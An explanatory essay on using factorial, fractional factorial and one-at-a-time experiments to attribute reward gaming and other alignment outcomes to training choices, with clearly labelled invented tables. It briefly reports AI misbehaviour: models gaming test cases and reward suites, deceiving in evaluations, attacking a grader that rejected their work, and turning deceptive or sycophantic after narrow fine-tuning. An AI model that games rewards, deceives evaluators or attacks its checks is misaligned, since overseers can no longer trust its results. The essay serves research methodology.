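# Factorial and fractional factorial designs for attributing alignment outcomes to training choices

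## Training choices, alignment outcomes and what it means for factors to interact

A factorial experiment changes several things at once, in planned combinations, so that the experimenter can work out what each change did and whether one altered the effect of another. The method suits the study of how training choices affect language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make dozens of choices when they train such a model. The finished model may be honest, or it may game its reward, which means scoring well in training without doing what the score is meant to measure. Honesty and reward gaming are alignment outcomes, measured behaviours that bear on whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Several training choices may be responsible for any such outcome, alone or together.

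The question arises because models have, on the whole, behaved better than early alignment theory predicted. Much of that theory pictured an advanced AI as an optimiser with its own goals. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?* (2026) lists the main fears: that capable agents would tend to seek resources and preserve themselves, that optimisers would exploit the literal wording of an objective, that a model would learn a goal that fitted the training data but differed from the intended goal in other situations, and that a model might behave well in training so that it could defect later. Paul Christiano, who worked on the early projects to train models on human judgements, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers thought the basic strategy impractical, and that the first project then went surprisingly well.

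By late 2025 some researchers thought the fears had largely failed to come true. Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, had produced far less reward gaming than expected, and that each new release seemed to have less of it. Jan Leike of Anthropic describes less steady progress in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning behaved in worrying ways. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed its test cases, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived in evaluations. Anthropic then ran automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. On that measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, the models of September and November 2025 did much better than those of May.

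*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but says the improvement is too small given the higher stakes. The Cosmos Institute's essay, which is sympathetic to the good news, also reports that Anthropic's Mythos model tried to attack the grader that had rejected its work. The improvement to be explained is therefore a tendency with many exceptions.

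People have proposed four explanations. The KL-penalty explanation is that a term in the training objective penalizes a model for moving away from the model it started as, which keeps it from drifting far enough to exploit errors in its reward. The short-episode explanation is that developers have rewarded models for work over short spans, which teaches a model to collect reward within the span and gives it little reason to develop goals beyond it. The easy-checking explanation is that people or programs can still tell whether the work is good, so training mostly rewards the right thing. The pretraining explanation is that a large model has already absorbed human norms from human text, and later training only has to bring them out.

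These reasons are compatible, and some people hold several at once. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger calls current models "pretty well aligned" and gives three of the four reasons: people can still review what the models do, developers have done little training on long tasks in the real world, and reinforcement learning so far has mostly drawn out characters already present in the pretrained model. Rohin Shah, who heads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, made the short-episode argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, guessing that developers would train over "a week or a month at most". He added that success on current systems is weak evidence about future ones, because people can still follow what current systems do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model learns to simulate many characters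 from its pretraining text and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

We therefore need to know how much each choice contributes and how that contribution depends on the other choices. The Cosmos Institute's essay discusses whether richer pretraining, better data or better interventions afterwards deserve the credit when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better aligned than Claude 3 Sonnet. We cannot tell by comparing the two released models, since they probably differ in all of these respects.

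### The four training choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with a pretrained model that developers have already tuned on example answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then produces answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The weak point is the reward model, which has errors that the language model can learn to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason for adding the KL penalty, and writes the objective in essentially this form:

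$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the trained model π, and r is the answer's reward. The reference model π_ref is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the log-probability π assigns to the answer minus the log-probability π_ref assigns to it. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π favours answers that π_ref would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

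The effect of β is easier to see from the optimal policy than from the objective. Lambert derives this policy in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives a gamed answer once in 10,000 tries, and that answer earns one point more reward than any other. At β = 1, its odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, and its probability stays below three in 10,000. At β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the model gives the gamed answer about 69 per cent of the time. If the gamed answer earned no extra reward, β would not change its odds. Actual training need not reach this optimum, but the arithmetic shows why people might attribute a large effect to the penalty.

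A verifiable reward replaces the learned reward model with a check, such as a test suite for code or a known answer for a mathematics problem. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the large language model of that name, says that rule-based rewards are precise but cover only what a rule can express, while learned reward models give steady signals that are more open to gaming. A verifiable reward can still be wrong, because the check itself may be faulty. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of tasks for models that work through a computer's command line, each with its own tests. When they had a language model review the tasks, it marked 76.4 per cent as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9 per cent as leaking the answer. They repaired the tasks they could and dropped the rest.

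Episode length is how many tokens (pieces of words) or actions the model produces before it is rewarded. Ivison and colleagues allowed up to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls, and the model typically took 25 to 30 steps on their tasks. Joe Carlsmith argues that length affects how likely a model is to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. *power seeking agents will likely be developed* (2026) goes further, arguing that today's models are still largely imitators of text and that reinforcement learning over long horizons will turn them into agents that choose actions for their consequences. Hubinger's example is Vending-Bench, an evaluation in which a model runs a small business. A developer who trained a model on it would be rewarding the model for acquiring resources. These claims about goals are only arguments so far, and measurements of how length affects a model's goals would be more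 useful.

The remaining choice is the scale of the pretrained model. In its essay, the Cosmos Institute expects alignment to deepen with scale because larger models learn richer representations of human norms. An experimenter can vary scale while holding the rest of the recipe fixed. Ivison and colleagues, for example, applied their recipe to models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters.

Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now omit the KL penalty. The GLM-5 team removed it from their reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 also omit it. In the Tmax work, by Lambert's account, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then makes no reference to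 the starting model. There may still be some limit on how far the model moves, because models that learn from their own samples tend towards solutions near where they began, according to Lambert's summary of the research.

The small published sweeps have given conflicting results. *AGPO* (2026) compared β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 and kept zero, because accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 77.2 to 76.3 per cent as the penalty grew. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which worked on database queries, got about 2 per cent better accuracy by starting β at 0.005 and stepping it down to zero than by keeping it at zero throughout. Both sweeps measured task success, so they help predict what developers will choose but provide almost no evidence about honesty or reward gaming.

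Lambert explains the shift by arguing that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so the penalty is less necessary. This claim is about two training choices in combination, and it is hard to test from the historical record because many developers dropped the penalty in the same years in which they moved to verifiable rewards and longer episodes. Comparing an older model with a newer one therefore combines the effects of all these changes in a single difference, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

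### Main effects and interactions

To separate the changes, an experimenter has to set them deliberately. A factor is a training choice that the experimenter sets, and a level is one of its settings. A run is one complete training of a model under one combination of levels and one random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data. When each factor has two levels, experimenters usually code them +1 and −1, as Pashley and Bind (2021) do in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*.

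The four choices above then become four factors:

- K is the KL penalty: +1 strong, −1 weak or absent.
- L is episode length: +1 short, −1 long.
- V is the source of the reward: +1 verifiable, −1 a learned reward model.
- S is the scale of the pretrained model: +1 large, −1 small.

Four factors at two levels each make 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For each one, the table gives the percentage of tasks on which the model games its reward, so lower is better. The figures are invented, and each represents an average over enough runs that chance differences between seeds don't matter.

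*Invented figures: percentage of tasks on which the model games its reward*

| K (KL penalty) | V (verifiable reward) | S (large model) | Short episodes (L = +1) | Long episodes (L = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 30 | 34 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 36 | 40 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 10 | 14 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 16 | 20 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 16 | 20 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 14 | 18 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 12 | 16 |
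| +1 | +1 | +1 | 10 | 14 |

The main effect of a factor is the average outcome at its high level minus the average at its low level, over all settings of the other factors. For K, the eight outcomes under a strong penalty average 15 and the eight under a weak one average 25, so the main effect is −10 percentage points. The same calculation gives −4 for L (18 against 22), −12 for V (14 against 26) and +2 for S (21 against 19). The main effects alone suggest that the verifiable reward helped most, the KL penalty nearly as much, and short episodes a little, while a larger model made the outcome slightly worse.

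The penalty's main effect of −10 points is badly misleading because it averages two very different changes. Averaged over L and S, strengthening the penalty reduces gaming from 35 per cent to 17 with a learned reward, a drop of 18 points, but only from 15 per cent to 13 with a verifiable reward, a drop of 2.

An interaction is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the level of another. As a contrast, it is half the difference between the two effects. Here that is

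$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-2)-(-18)\big] = +8.$$

The interaction is the same whichever factor comes first. The verifiable reward lowers gaming by 20 points under a weak penalty and by 4 under a strong one, and half the difference between −4 and −20 is again +8. The sign is positive because the two measures overlap, so each reduces gaming by less when the other is already in place. Subtracting the separate drops of 18 points for the penalty and 20 for the verifiable reward from 35 would give a predicted gaming rate of −3 per cent of tasks, but the rate with both measures is 13 per cent.

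The penalty removes about half of the gaming under a learned reward and about an eighth under a verifiable one, so its smaller effect under a verifiable reward is only partly due to there being less gaming to remove. Comparing proportions is useful because two factors that each cut an outcome by a fixed proportion will show an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios.

Pashley and Bind give a recipe that does the same calculation mechanically. For a main effect, multiply each outcome by the +1 or −1 in that factor's column, add up, and divide by half the number of combinations (here 8). For an interaction, first multiply the two factors' columns together and use the product as the column. Applied to the table, the recipe recovers the equation that generated it:

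$$y = 20 - 5K - 2L - 6V + S + 4KV - 2KS$$

Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units. The equation has no term combining L with another factor, so short episodes lower gaming by 4 points in every row.

Suppose one laboratory trains against a learned reward model and another against test suites, and each tries its recipe with and without the penalty. The first finds that the penalty matters a great deal, and the second finds that it hardly matters. In this invented example both are right, and more runs at either laboratory would not resolve their disagreement. Real recipes could work this way. In Lambert's formula, the extra reward for gaming and the coefficient β enter only as a ratio, so a check that gives gaming no extra reward creates no increase in gaming for the penalty to limit.

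Interactions also occur in actual training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measures how much successful practice a model needed to learn under twelve variations of one training recipe. One variation added a KL penalty with β = 1, far above the more usual 0.04. Another rescaled each answer's score by the spread of scores in its group. With both changes, the model needed about as much successful practice as with neither, so if either change alone increases the amount needed, adding the other cancels the increase. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the study measured only the practice needed to learn, so the result is evidence that training choices can interact but doesn't show how they affect honesty.

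The table shows a second interaction, between the penalty and scale. Under a weak penalty, the large model games its reward more than the small one (28 per cent against 22). Under a strong penalty, it games its reward less (14 per cent against 16). The two effects of scale, +6 and −2, average to the main effect of +2 and give an interaction of −4. The main effect alone suggests that a larger model is slightly worse, which is false for every recipe with a strong penalty.

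## The case for changing one training choice at a time

The most common experiment on a training recipe is an ablation, which removes or changes one part and leaves the rest as it was. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) catalogued 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers. About two in five removed a component and the rest modified one. Nearly half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference, between 2023 and 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations.

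A developer with one recipe in use wants to know whether dropping the KL penalty would make that recipe worse, and seldom needs to know the penalty's average effect over sixteen recipes. Training the recipe with and without the penalty answers the question directly. The result also reflects how the penalty interacts with the recipe's other choices, because both runs include them.

Changing one factor at a time also requires few runs. With ten factors at two levels, an experimenter needs 11 combinations to change each factor separately from a common starting point, and 1,024 to cross them all. An unfinished series is still useful, because each run can be compared with the starting recipe as soon as it ends. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), the engineer Daniel Frey recalls asking a maker of farm equipment for the reports on about 30 experiments it had planned. The company could produce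 only about five because it had never finished the other experiments.

### Adapting after each run

An experimenter who changes one factor at a time can also learn from each result before choosing the next run. In an adaptive one-factor-at-a-time experiment, the experimenter measures a starting recipe, changes one factor, and reverses the change unless the outcome improves. The experimenter then changes the next factor, starting from the best recipe so far.

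Suppose a developer tries this on the invented table, starting with a weak penalty, a learned reward, a small model and long episodes. With these settings, the model games its reward on 34 per cent of tasks. A strong penalty lowers the rate to 20 per cent, then a verifiable reward lowers it to 16, a larger model to 14 and short episodes to 10. The developer has tried five of the sixteen combinations and reached the lowest rate in the table.

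Frey's explanation of why this works starts from a model with main effects, interactions between pairs of factors, and random error. In such a model, moving factor i from −1 to +1 changes the expected outcome by

$$\Delta_i = 2\Big(\beta_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

where β_i is the factor's own coefficient, β_ij is its interaction coefficient with factor j, and x_j is the current level of factor j. The experimenter sees only the total and cannot tell how much of it comes from interactions. But keeping a change whenever the total is favourable captures the benefit of both. By Frey's calculation, any particular interaction ends up working in the experimenter's favour perhaps 60 per cent of the time, and the largest one up to 80 per cent of the time. With seven factors and little noise, eight runs out of a possible 128 gained about 80 per cent of the available improvement. Wang,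 in *Sequential optimization through adaptive design of experiments* (2007), a thesis that Frey co-supervised, gives the procedure a Bayesian rationale, as an efficient response to information that arrives one run at a time.

The natural alternative to changing one choice at a time is a fractional factorial design of the same size, a balanced subset of the combinations chosen before any run begins. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer compared the two by simulation in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (2003). They took 66 measured outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments in engineering, added random error of various sizes, and used each method to choose the best settings from an equal number of runs. They scored the average of all combinations as 0 and the best combination as 100.

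*Average percentage of the possible improvement: adaptive method / fraction of equal size*

| Share of variation due to interactions | No random error | Error half the size of factor effects | Error equal to factor effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| 10–25% | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| 25–50% | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Over 50% | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

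The adaptive method tended to do better when random error was less than a quarter of the factor effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of them. The comparison used the smallest fractions available, in which the estimate of each main effect also includes interactions, so a large interaction can lead the experimenter to choose the wrong level of a factor. In one example, on the porosity of a sprayed coating, the fraction never identified the best combination, even with no random error. However, fractions average over more runs, so random error affects them less.

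Interactions account for 23 per cent of the variation among the sixteen outcomes in the invented table, which puts it in the second row. The full results for that row show that the two methods perform equally well when error is about 0.4 times the size of the factor effects, or roughly 4 percentage points of gaming for the invented table. If identical training runs differed by less than that, the adaptive method would probably lower the rate more. This is only a rough guide, because the simulations drew on experiments from factories and laboratories rather than on language models, and none of those experiments had more than six factors.

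Older advice was more cautious. In *One-at-a-Time Plans* (1973), Cuthbert Daniel called such experiments economical when the expected main effects are large compared with random error, as a rule of thumb three or four times as large, and warned that interactions between pairs of factors could bias them. In a lecture for MIT OpenCourseWare, Frey sets a much looser limit. When interactions are about a quarter the size of main effects, which Frey considers typical, the adaptive method performs better until the error is as large as the main effects. A good starting point helped more than changing the factors in a good order, which is encouraging for a developer who already has a decent recipe.

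Foster (2009), in *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*, recommends adaptive runs when someone needs an improvement immediately or doesn't yet know sensible ranges for the factors. Foster also wants results to arrive quickly, which is difficult with large language models because the developer has to wait for each run to end before choosing the next. The runs of a fixed design can all happen at the same time.

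Frey adds the condition that the goal is improvement, not knowledge of where the improvement came from. The invented table shows why this matters. Suppose the developer starts from the same recipe but tries the verifiable reward first. Gaming falls from 34 per cent to 14. A strong penalty then raises it to 16, so the developer drops the penalty. A large model raises it to 20, so the developer drops that too. Short episodes then lower it to 10. Both searches end at 10 per cent, but the penalty appears to reduce gaming by 14 points in the first and to increase it by 2 in the second. Some orders also miss the best result. Trying scale, the penalty, the reward and episode length in that order ends at 12 per cent, because the developer rejects the large model before the penalty has made it useful.

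### Leave-one-out ablation in large training runs

Leave-one-out ablation starts with a finished recipe and returns one part at a time to its old setting. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used it on a very large scale in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They first tried individual changes on a baseline recipe without a KL penalty, training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Most of these early runs took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted its parts one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each.

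The case for changing one choice at a time is strong when each run takes 16,000 GPU-hours. ScaleRL has eight main parts, including the loss function, the method of averaging the loss and the numerical precision of the final layer. Running the full recipe once, and then once with each part reverted, would take nine runs and 144,000 GPU-hours. Testing every combination of the eight reversions would take 256 runs and about 4.1 million GPU-hours.

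Khatri and colleagues got more from each run than a final score. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems throughout training and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. An ablation can therefore show whether a part raises the ceiling or only helps the model reach it sooner. To judge which differences were real, the team ran the full recipe three times and used the spread to set an error margin of ±0.02 on the ceiling.

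Most of the reversions reached a similar ceiling. They differed mainly in efficiency, which the team compared by refitting the curves with the same ceiling for every run and looking at their slopes. For example, going back to DAPO, an older loss function, lowered the slope B from 2.01 to 1.77.

In the early runs on the baseline, computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing DAPO with a newer loss also raised it by a large margin. Undoing either change in the finished recipe made little difference to the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues explain that the precision fix reduces numerical errors to which the older losses are especially sensitive. If so, the new loss removes much of the need for the fix, and each change would look dispensable in leave-one-out runs that keep the other. The early runs were much shorter, so some of the contrast may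 come from extrapolating their curves, but an interaction seems the more likely reason.

The team kept the precision fix anyway, reasoning that a part that looks redundant in one setting can matter in another. Removing it from ScaleRL did hurt performance on a larger model with a different architecture. They measured only success at mathematics and some programming, so the study is a good example of how to run ablations but provides no direct evidence about honesty or reward gaming.

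### One change to a leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, changed a single component that is much more closely connected to reward gaming. A test suite that can't reject a particular wrong program will reward that program every time it appears. Zhang studied what happens to a model trained on such a suite, and registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

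The experiment had two arms. In both, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 short programming problems from the MBPP collection, for 400 steps with the same five seeds. The leaky arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per problem. The hardened arm rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per problem from the MBPP+ project. Zhang then tested the models from both arms on 292 other problems, using the larger kind of test suite to score both.

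The hardened arm finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap below 1.5 points, and the bound stayed below that under six methods of calculation. Both arms also did better than the untrained model, so the small gap doesn't come from two failed runs. But with five seeds, the experiment could not reliably detect a true gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, so it bounds the size of any harm without showing whether there was any.

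The leak raised the training reward by 8.37 points, with no matching gain on the held-out problems. Zhang could predict which problems would give undeserved reward by sampling 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the problems this audit flagged, 45.9 per cent of rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the clean problems.

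Errors in the extra tests caused some of those failures. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 such answers and judged 47.57 per cent to be wrong code, down from 68.84 per cent before successive rounds of exclusions. This is reward gaming by a broad definition, but the wrong programs looked like ordinary mistakes, untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the wrong programs' share of the reward did not grow during training. Zhang concludes that the leaky suite rewarded existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit it.

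The overall gap again stayed within the margin in two replications, one with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the other with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The audit predicted the leaks in both, and 45 per cent of the doubtful answers from DeepSeek and 63 per cent of those from Llama were actually wrong code. The Llama result is weaker because its uncertainty extended past the margin on the held-out MBPP problems alone. Zhang found no growth in exploitation in further runs of 800 steps, with three seeds per model, but the Llama runs had about a 63 per cent chance of missing a rise of about four points.

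This is a very clean single-change experiment. The arms differed only in the suite, so Zhang can attribute the extra reward to it, but the two suites share no tests on most problems, so the change replaced the tests instead of just adding to them. The experiment also covered a narrow range of settings, with β at zero, answers of at most 640 tokens, and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. A leaky suite might do more damage to a larger model or over longer episodes, and Zhang cites reports that pressure towards reward hacking grows with the length of the task. Running more seeds at the same settings would tighten the 0.75-point bound but would not show what happens at those other settings.

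### When one safeguard covers for another

The invented table shows how misleading measurements against such a background can be. With all four factors at their high levels, the model games its reward on 10 per cent of tasks. Removing only the KL penalty raises this to 16 per cent, and removing only the verifiable reward raises it to 14 per cent. Removing both raises it to 36 per cent, an increase of 26 points, whereas a developer who added the two separate increases might reasonably expect about 10.

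Both ablations are accurate for the recipe in use, but they don't show that the two safeguards are minor. Because the safeguards overlap, removing the penalty from the full recipe shows an effect of only 6 points, even though the penalty is worth 22 points here when the reward is learned.

Single changes also don't divide the credit for an improvement, because their effects may not add up to the total. Going from the all-low recipe to the all-high one reduces gaming by 24 points. Reversing one measure at a time from the all-high recipe increases gaming by 6 points for the penalty, 4 for short episodes, 4 for the verifiable reward and 2 for the large model, a total of 16. Adding each measure alone to the all-low recipe gives reductions of 14, 4, 20 and −6 points, in the same order, a total of 32. The large model changes from a slight help to a clear harm depending on the starting recipe.

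A team can go wrong by relying on old ablations. It might drop the penalty because doing so loses only 6 points, and later replace the test suite with a learned reward because the original ablation showed a loss of 4. With the penalty gone, that replacement now loses 20. Repeating the second ablation after dropping the penalty would catch this, but it requires one more training run (or several, if identical runs differ much).

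A developer who already suspects that two safeguards overlap can also test the recipe with both removed, which completes all four combinations of that pair. It is harder to know which pair to suspect, and four factors make six pairs. Checking every pair around the all-high recipe takes 11 of the 16 combinations, only five fewer than the full factorial.

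## The case for running every combination

A developer who has run the 11 combinations needed to check every pair of factors can complete the full factorial design of 16 by running the other five. Every run then contributes to the estimate of every effect. Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, argued for such designs in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). The station's director, Sir John Russell, had just written in the same journal that "only one question should be asked at a time" (Speed, 1990, *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*). Fisher called this view "wholly mistaken" and wrote that if we ask Nature a single question, "she will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been ...".

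Fisher's colleague Yates (1935) illustrated the point in *Complex Experiments* with two imaginary experimenters. One tests fertilizers on a single variety of a crop, and the other tests varieties under a single fertilizer treatment. After three years, the second announces that a different variety is better than the one the first has been using. The first now has results for a variety that nobody will grow, but can reply that the variety trials used a fertilizer treatment that nobody will recommend. Testing every variety with every treatment would have shown whether the response to fertilizer depends on the variety.

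Fisher also claimed that large crossed experiments are much more efficient than simple ones, even for someone who only wants to study one factor at a time. Two old fields at Rothamsted show why. On the wheat field, the estimated effect of a mineral salt rested mostly on the difference between two plots. The barley field crossed potash, superphosphate and several forms of nitrogen, so almost the whole field could be used to compare plots with and without potash, and also for the same comparison with superphosphate.

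The treatments in the barley field lay in strips, so a gradual change in the soil could look like an effect of nitrogen. Similarly, if all the runs with a strong KL penalty used one version of the training software, a difference between versions could look like an effect of the penalty. Assigning combinations to machines and dates at random guards against this.

### How each run contributes to every estimate

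With k factors at two levels, the general model for the outcome of a run is

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \cdots + \beta_{12\ldots k}\,x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k + \varepsilon$$

Each x is +1 or −1, and ε is random error with variance σ², the variance among runs that differ only in their seeds. The model has 2ᵏ coefficients, and a full factorial has 2ᵏ combinations, so the experimenter can estimate all of them. The estimate of any effect A is a contrast, a sum in which half of the outcomes count positively and half negatively:

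$$\hat{\tau}_A = \frac{1}{2^{k-1}} \sum_{j=1}^{2^k} g_{Aj}\,\bar{y}_j$$

Here ȳ_j is the average outcome for combination j, and g_Aj is the sign in column A for that combination. The formula extends the multiply-and-add calculation from the invented example to any number of factors.

The method works because the columns are orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two of them together, row by row, and adding up gives zero:

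$$\sum_{j} g_{Aj}\,g_{Bj} = 0 \quad \text{for } A \neq B$$

In the invented table, the reward is verifiable in four of the eight combinations with a strong penalty and four of the eight with a weak penalty. The main effect of the verifiable reward therefore adds the same amount to the strong-penalty and weak-penalty averages, and cancels out when they are compared. If every combination has the same number of runs and the same error variance, the formulas in Pashley and Bind imply that errors in the estimated effects are uncorrelated.

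Orthogonality also lets us divide the variation in outcomes among the effects. The squared coefficients in the equation for the invented table are 25 for the penalty, 4 for episode length, 36 for the verifiable reward, 1 for scale, and 16 and 4 for the two interactions. They add up to 86, and the interactions account for 20 of that, which is the 23 per cent mentioned earlier.

The gain in precision follows from counting runs. Suppose the experimenter makes N runs in total, spread evenly over the combinations. A main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each, so its variance is

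$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

Changing one factor at a time requires k + 1 settings, with N/(k + 1) runs each. The estimate of an effect compares just two of those settings, so its variance is

$$\frac{2(k+1)\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

With four factors and 16 runs, the variance of each estimated effect is 0.25σ² for the crossed design and 0.625σ² for the one-at-a-time design. The second figure assumes an even split of 3.2 runs for each of the five settings. The one-at-a-time design would need 40 runs to match the crossed design. Shifting runs to the starting recipe helps a little because every comparison uses it, but even the best possible split only lowers the variance to about 0.56σ².

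Yates demonstrated the same arithmetic with a set of scales. The obvious way to weigh seven light objects is to weigh each one alone and then make an eighth weighing with the scales empty. Yates instead weighed them in groups, with each object on the scales four times and off them four times. This reduces the variance of each estimated weight from 2σ² to 0.5σ², which matches the two formulas for k = 7 and N = 8. Eight of the 128 possible groupings are enough here because weights add without interacting.

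The derivation assumes that crossing doesn't make individual runs noisier. Another statistician, John Wishart, had warned that it would, because a larger experiment covers more varied soil. Yates replied with an example of 54 plots and three fertilizers at three levels each. Even if crossing doubled the error variance per plot, it would still estimate each main effect 50 per cent more efficiently, because three times as many plots contribute to each estimate. Crossing training choices could also add noise, for example if some combinations make training unstable. With four factors, though, the variance would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 to cancel the gain.

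### Factors with more than two levels

Testing a KL penalty at only two levels can't show whether a moderate penalty works better than both a weak and a strong one. A factor with *a* levels gives *a* − 1 independent comparisons, and its interaction with a factor of *b* levels gives (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1). For example, Yates analysed an experiment on oats with three varieties and four equally spaced amounts of nitrogen. Its twelve combinations gave two comparisons among varieties, three among amounts of nitrogen and six for the interaction.

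When a factor's levels have a natural order, the experimenter can divide the comparisons between them into a straight-line trend, a curve and more complicated shapes. In the oats experiment, the straight line accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation due to nitrogen. The same analysis would suit a penalty coefficient β set at four evenly spaced values, but not a factor such as the choice of base model, which has no natural order.

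The number of combinations is the product of the factors' numbers of levels. Four factors need 16 combinations at two levels each, 81 at three and 256 at four, and every additional two-level factor doubles the total. To limit the number of runs, Yates ran each combination once and estimated the random error from the interactions he expected to be negligible. But he advised against very complex designs where accidents are likely, because a missing result spoils the balance, as a collapsed training run might.

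### Eight models crossed with thirteen datasets

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a fully crossed experiment on emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Earlier studies had used different models, datasets and evaluations, so it was hard to tell which of these made their results differ. The team fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets, for 104 combinations, with the same training procedure and one seed.

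They tested the models on EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each dataset they left out test items on the same subject as the training data, because harmful answers there would only show that the model had learned the task. For twelve of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, which showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

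The score for each behaviour is the increase in its rate as a share of the largest increase possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model whose rate of misbehaviour rises from 20 per cent to 60 per cent scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets.

*Average effect of fine-tuning on each model*

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
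|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

A one-at-a-time version of this experiment would have needed only 20 fine-tuned models: 13 to compare the datasets on one base model, and 7 more to compare the other base models on one dataset. But its conclusions about the datasets would have depended heavily on which base model was used to compare them. On Qwen3.8-27B, every dataset would have looked almost harmless. Averaged over all eight base models, a sycophancy dataset scored 0.33, more than twice the score of a dataset of incorrect financial advice. That gap almost vanishes on Qwen3.8-27B, so the effect of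 the dataset must depend on the model.

The experiment provides less evidence about why the models differ. Size had no clear relationship with the score, and scores within the two same-family pairs (Gemma-3 at 4 and 12 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion) differed by at most 0.04. But the eight models also differ in architecture and in all their earlier training, so the "model" factor combines many choices. The common procedure may also not have been the same treatment for every model. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in Qwen3.8-27B these covered the attention parts of only 16 of the 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this could explain its near-zero result. They also warn that part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost capability.

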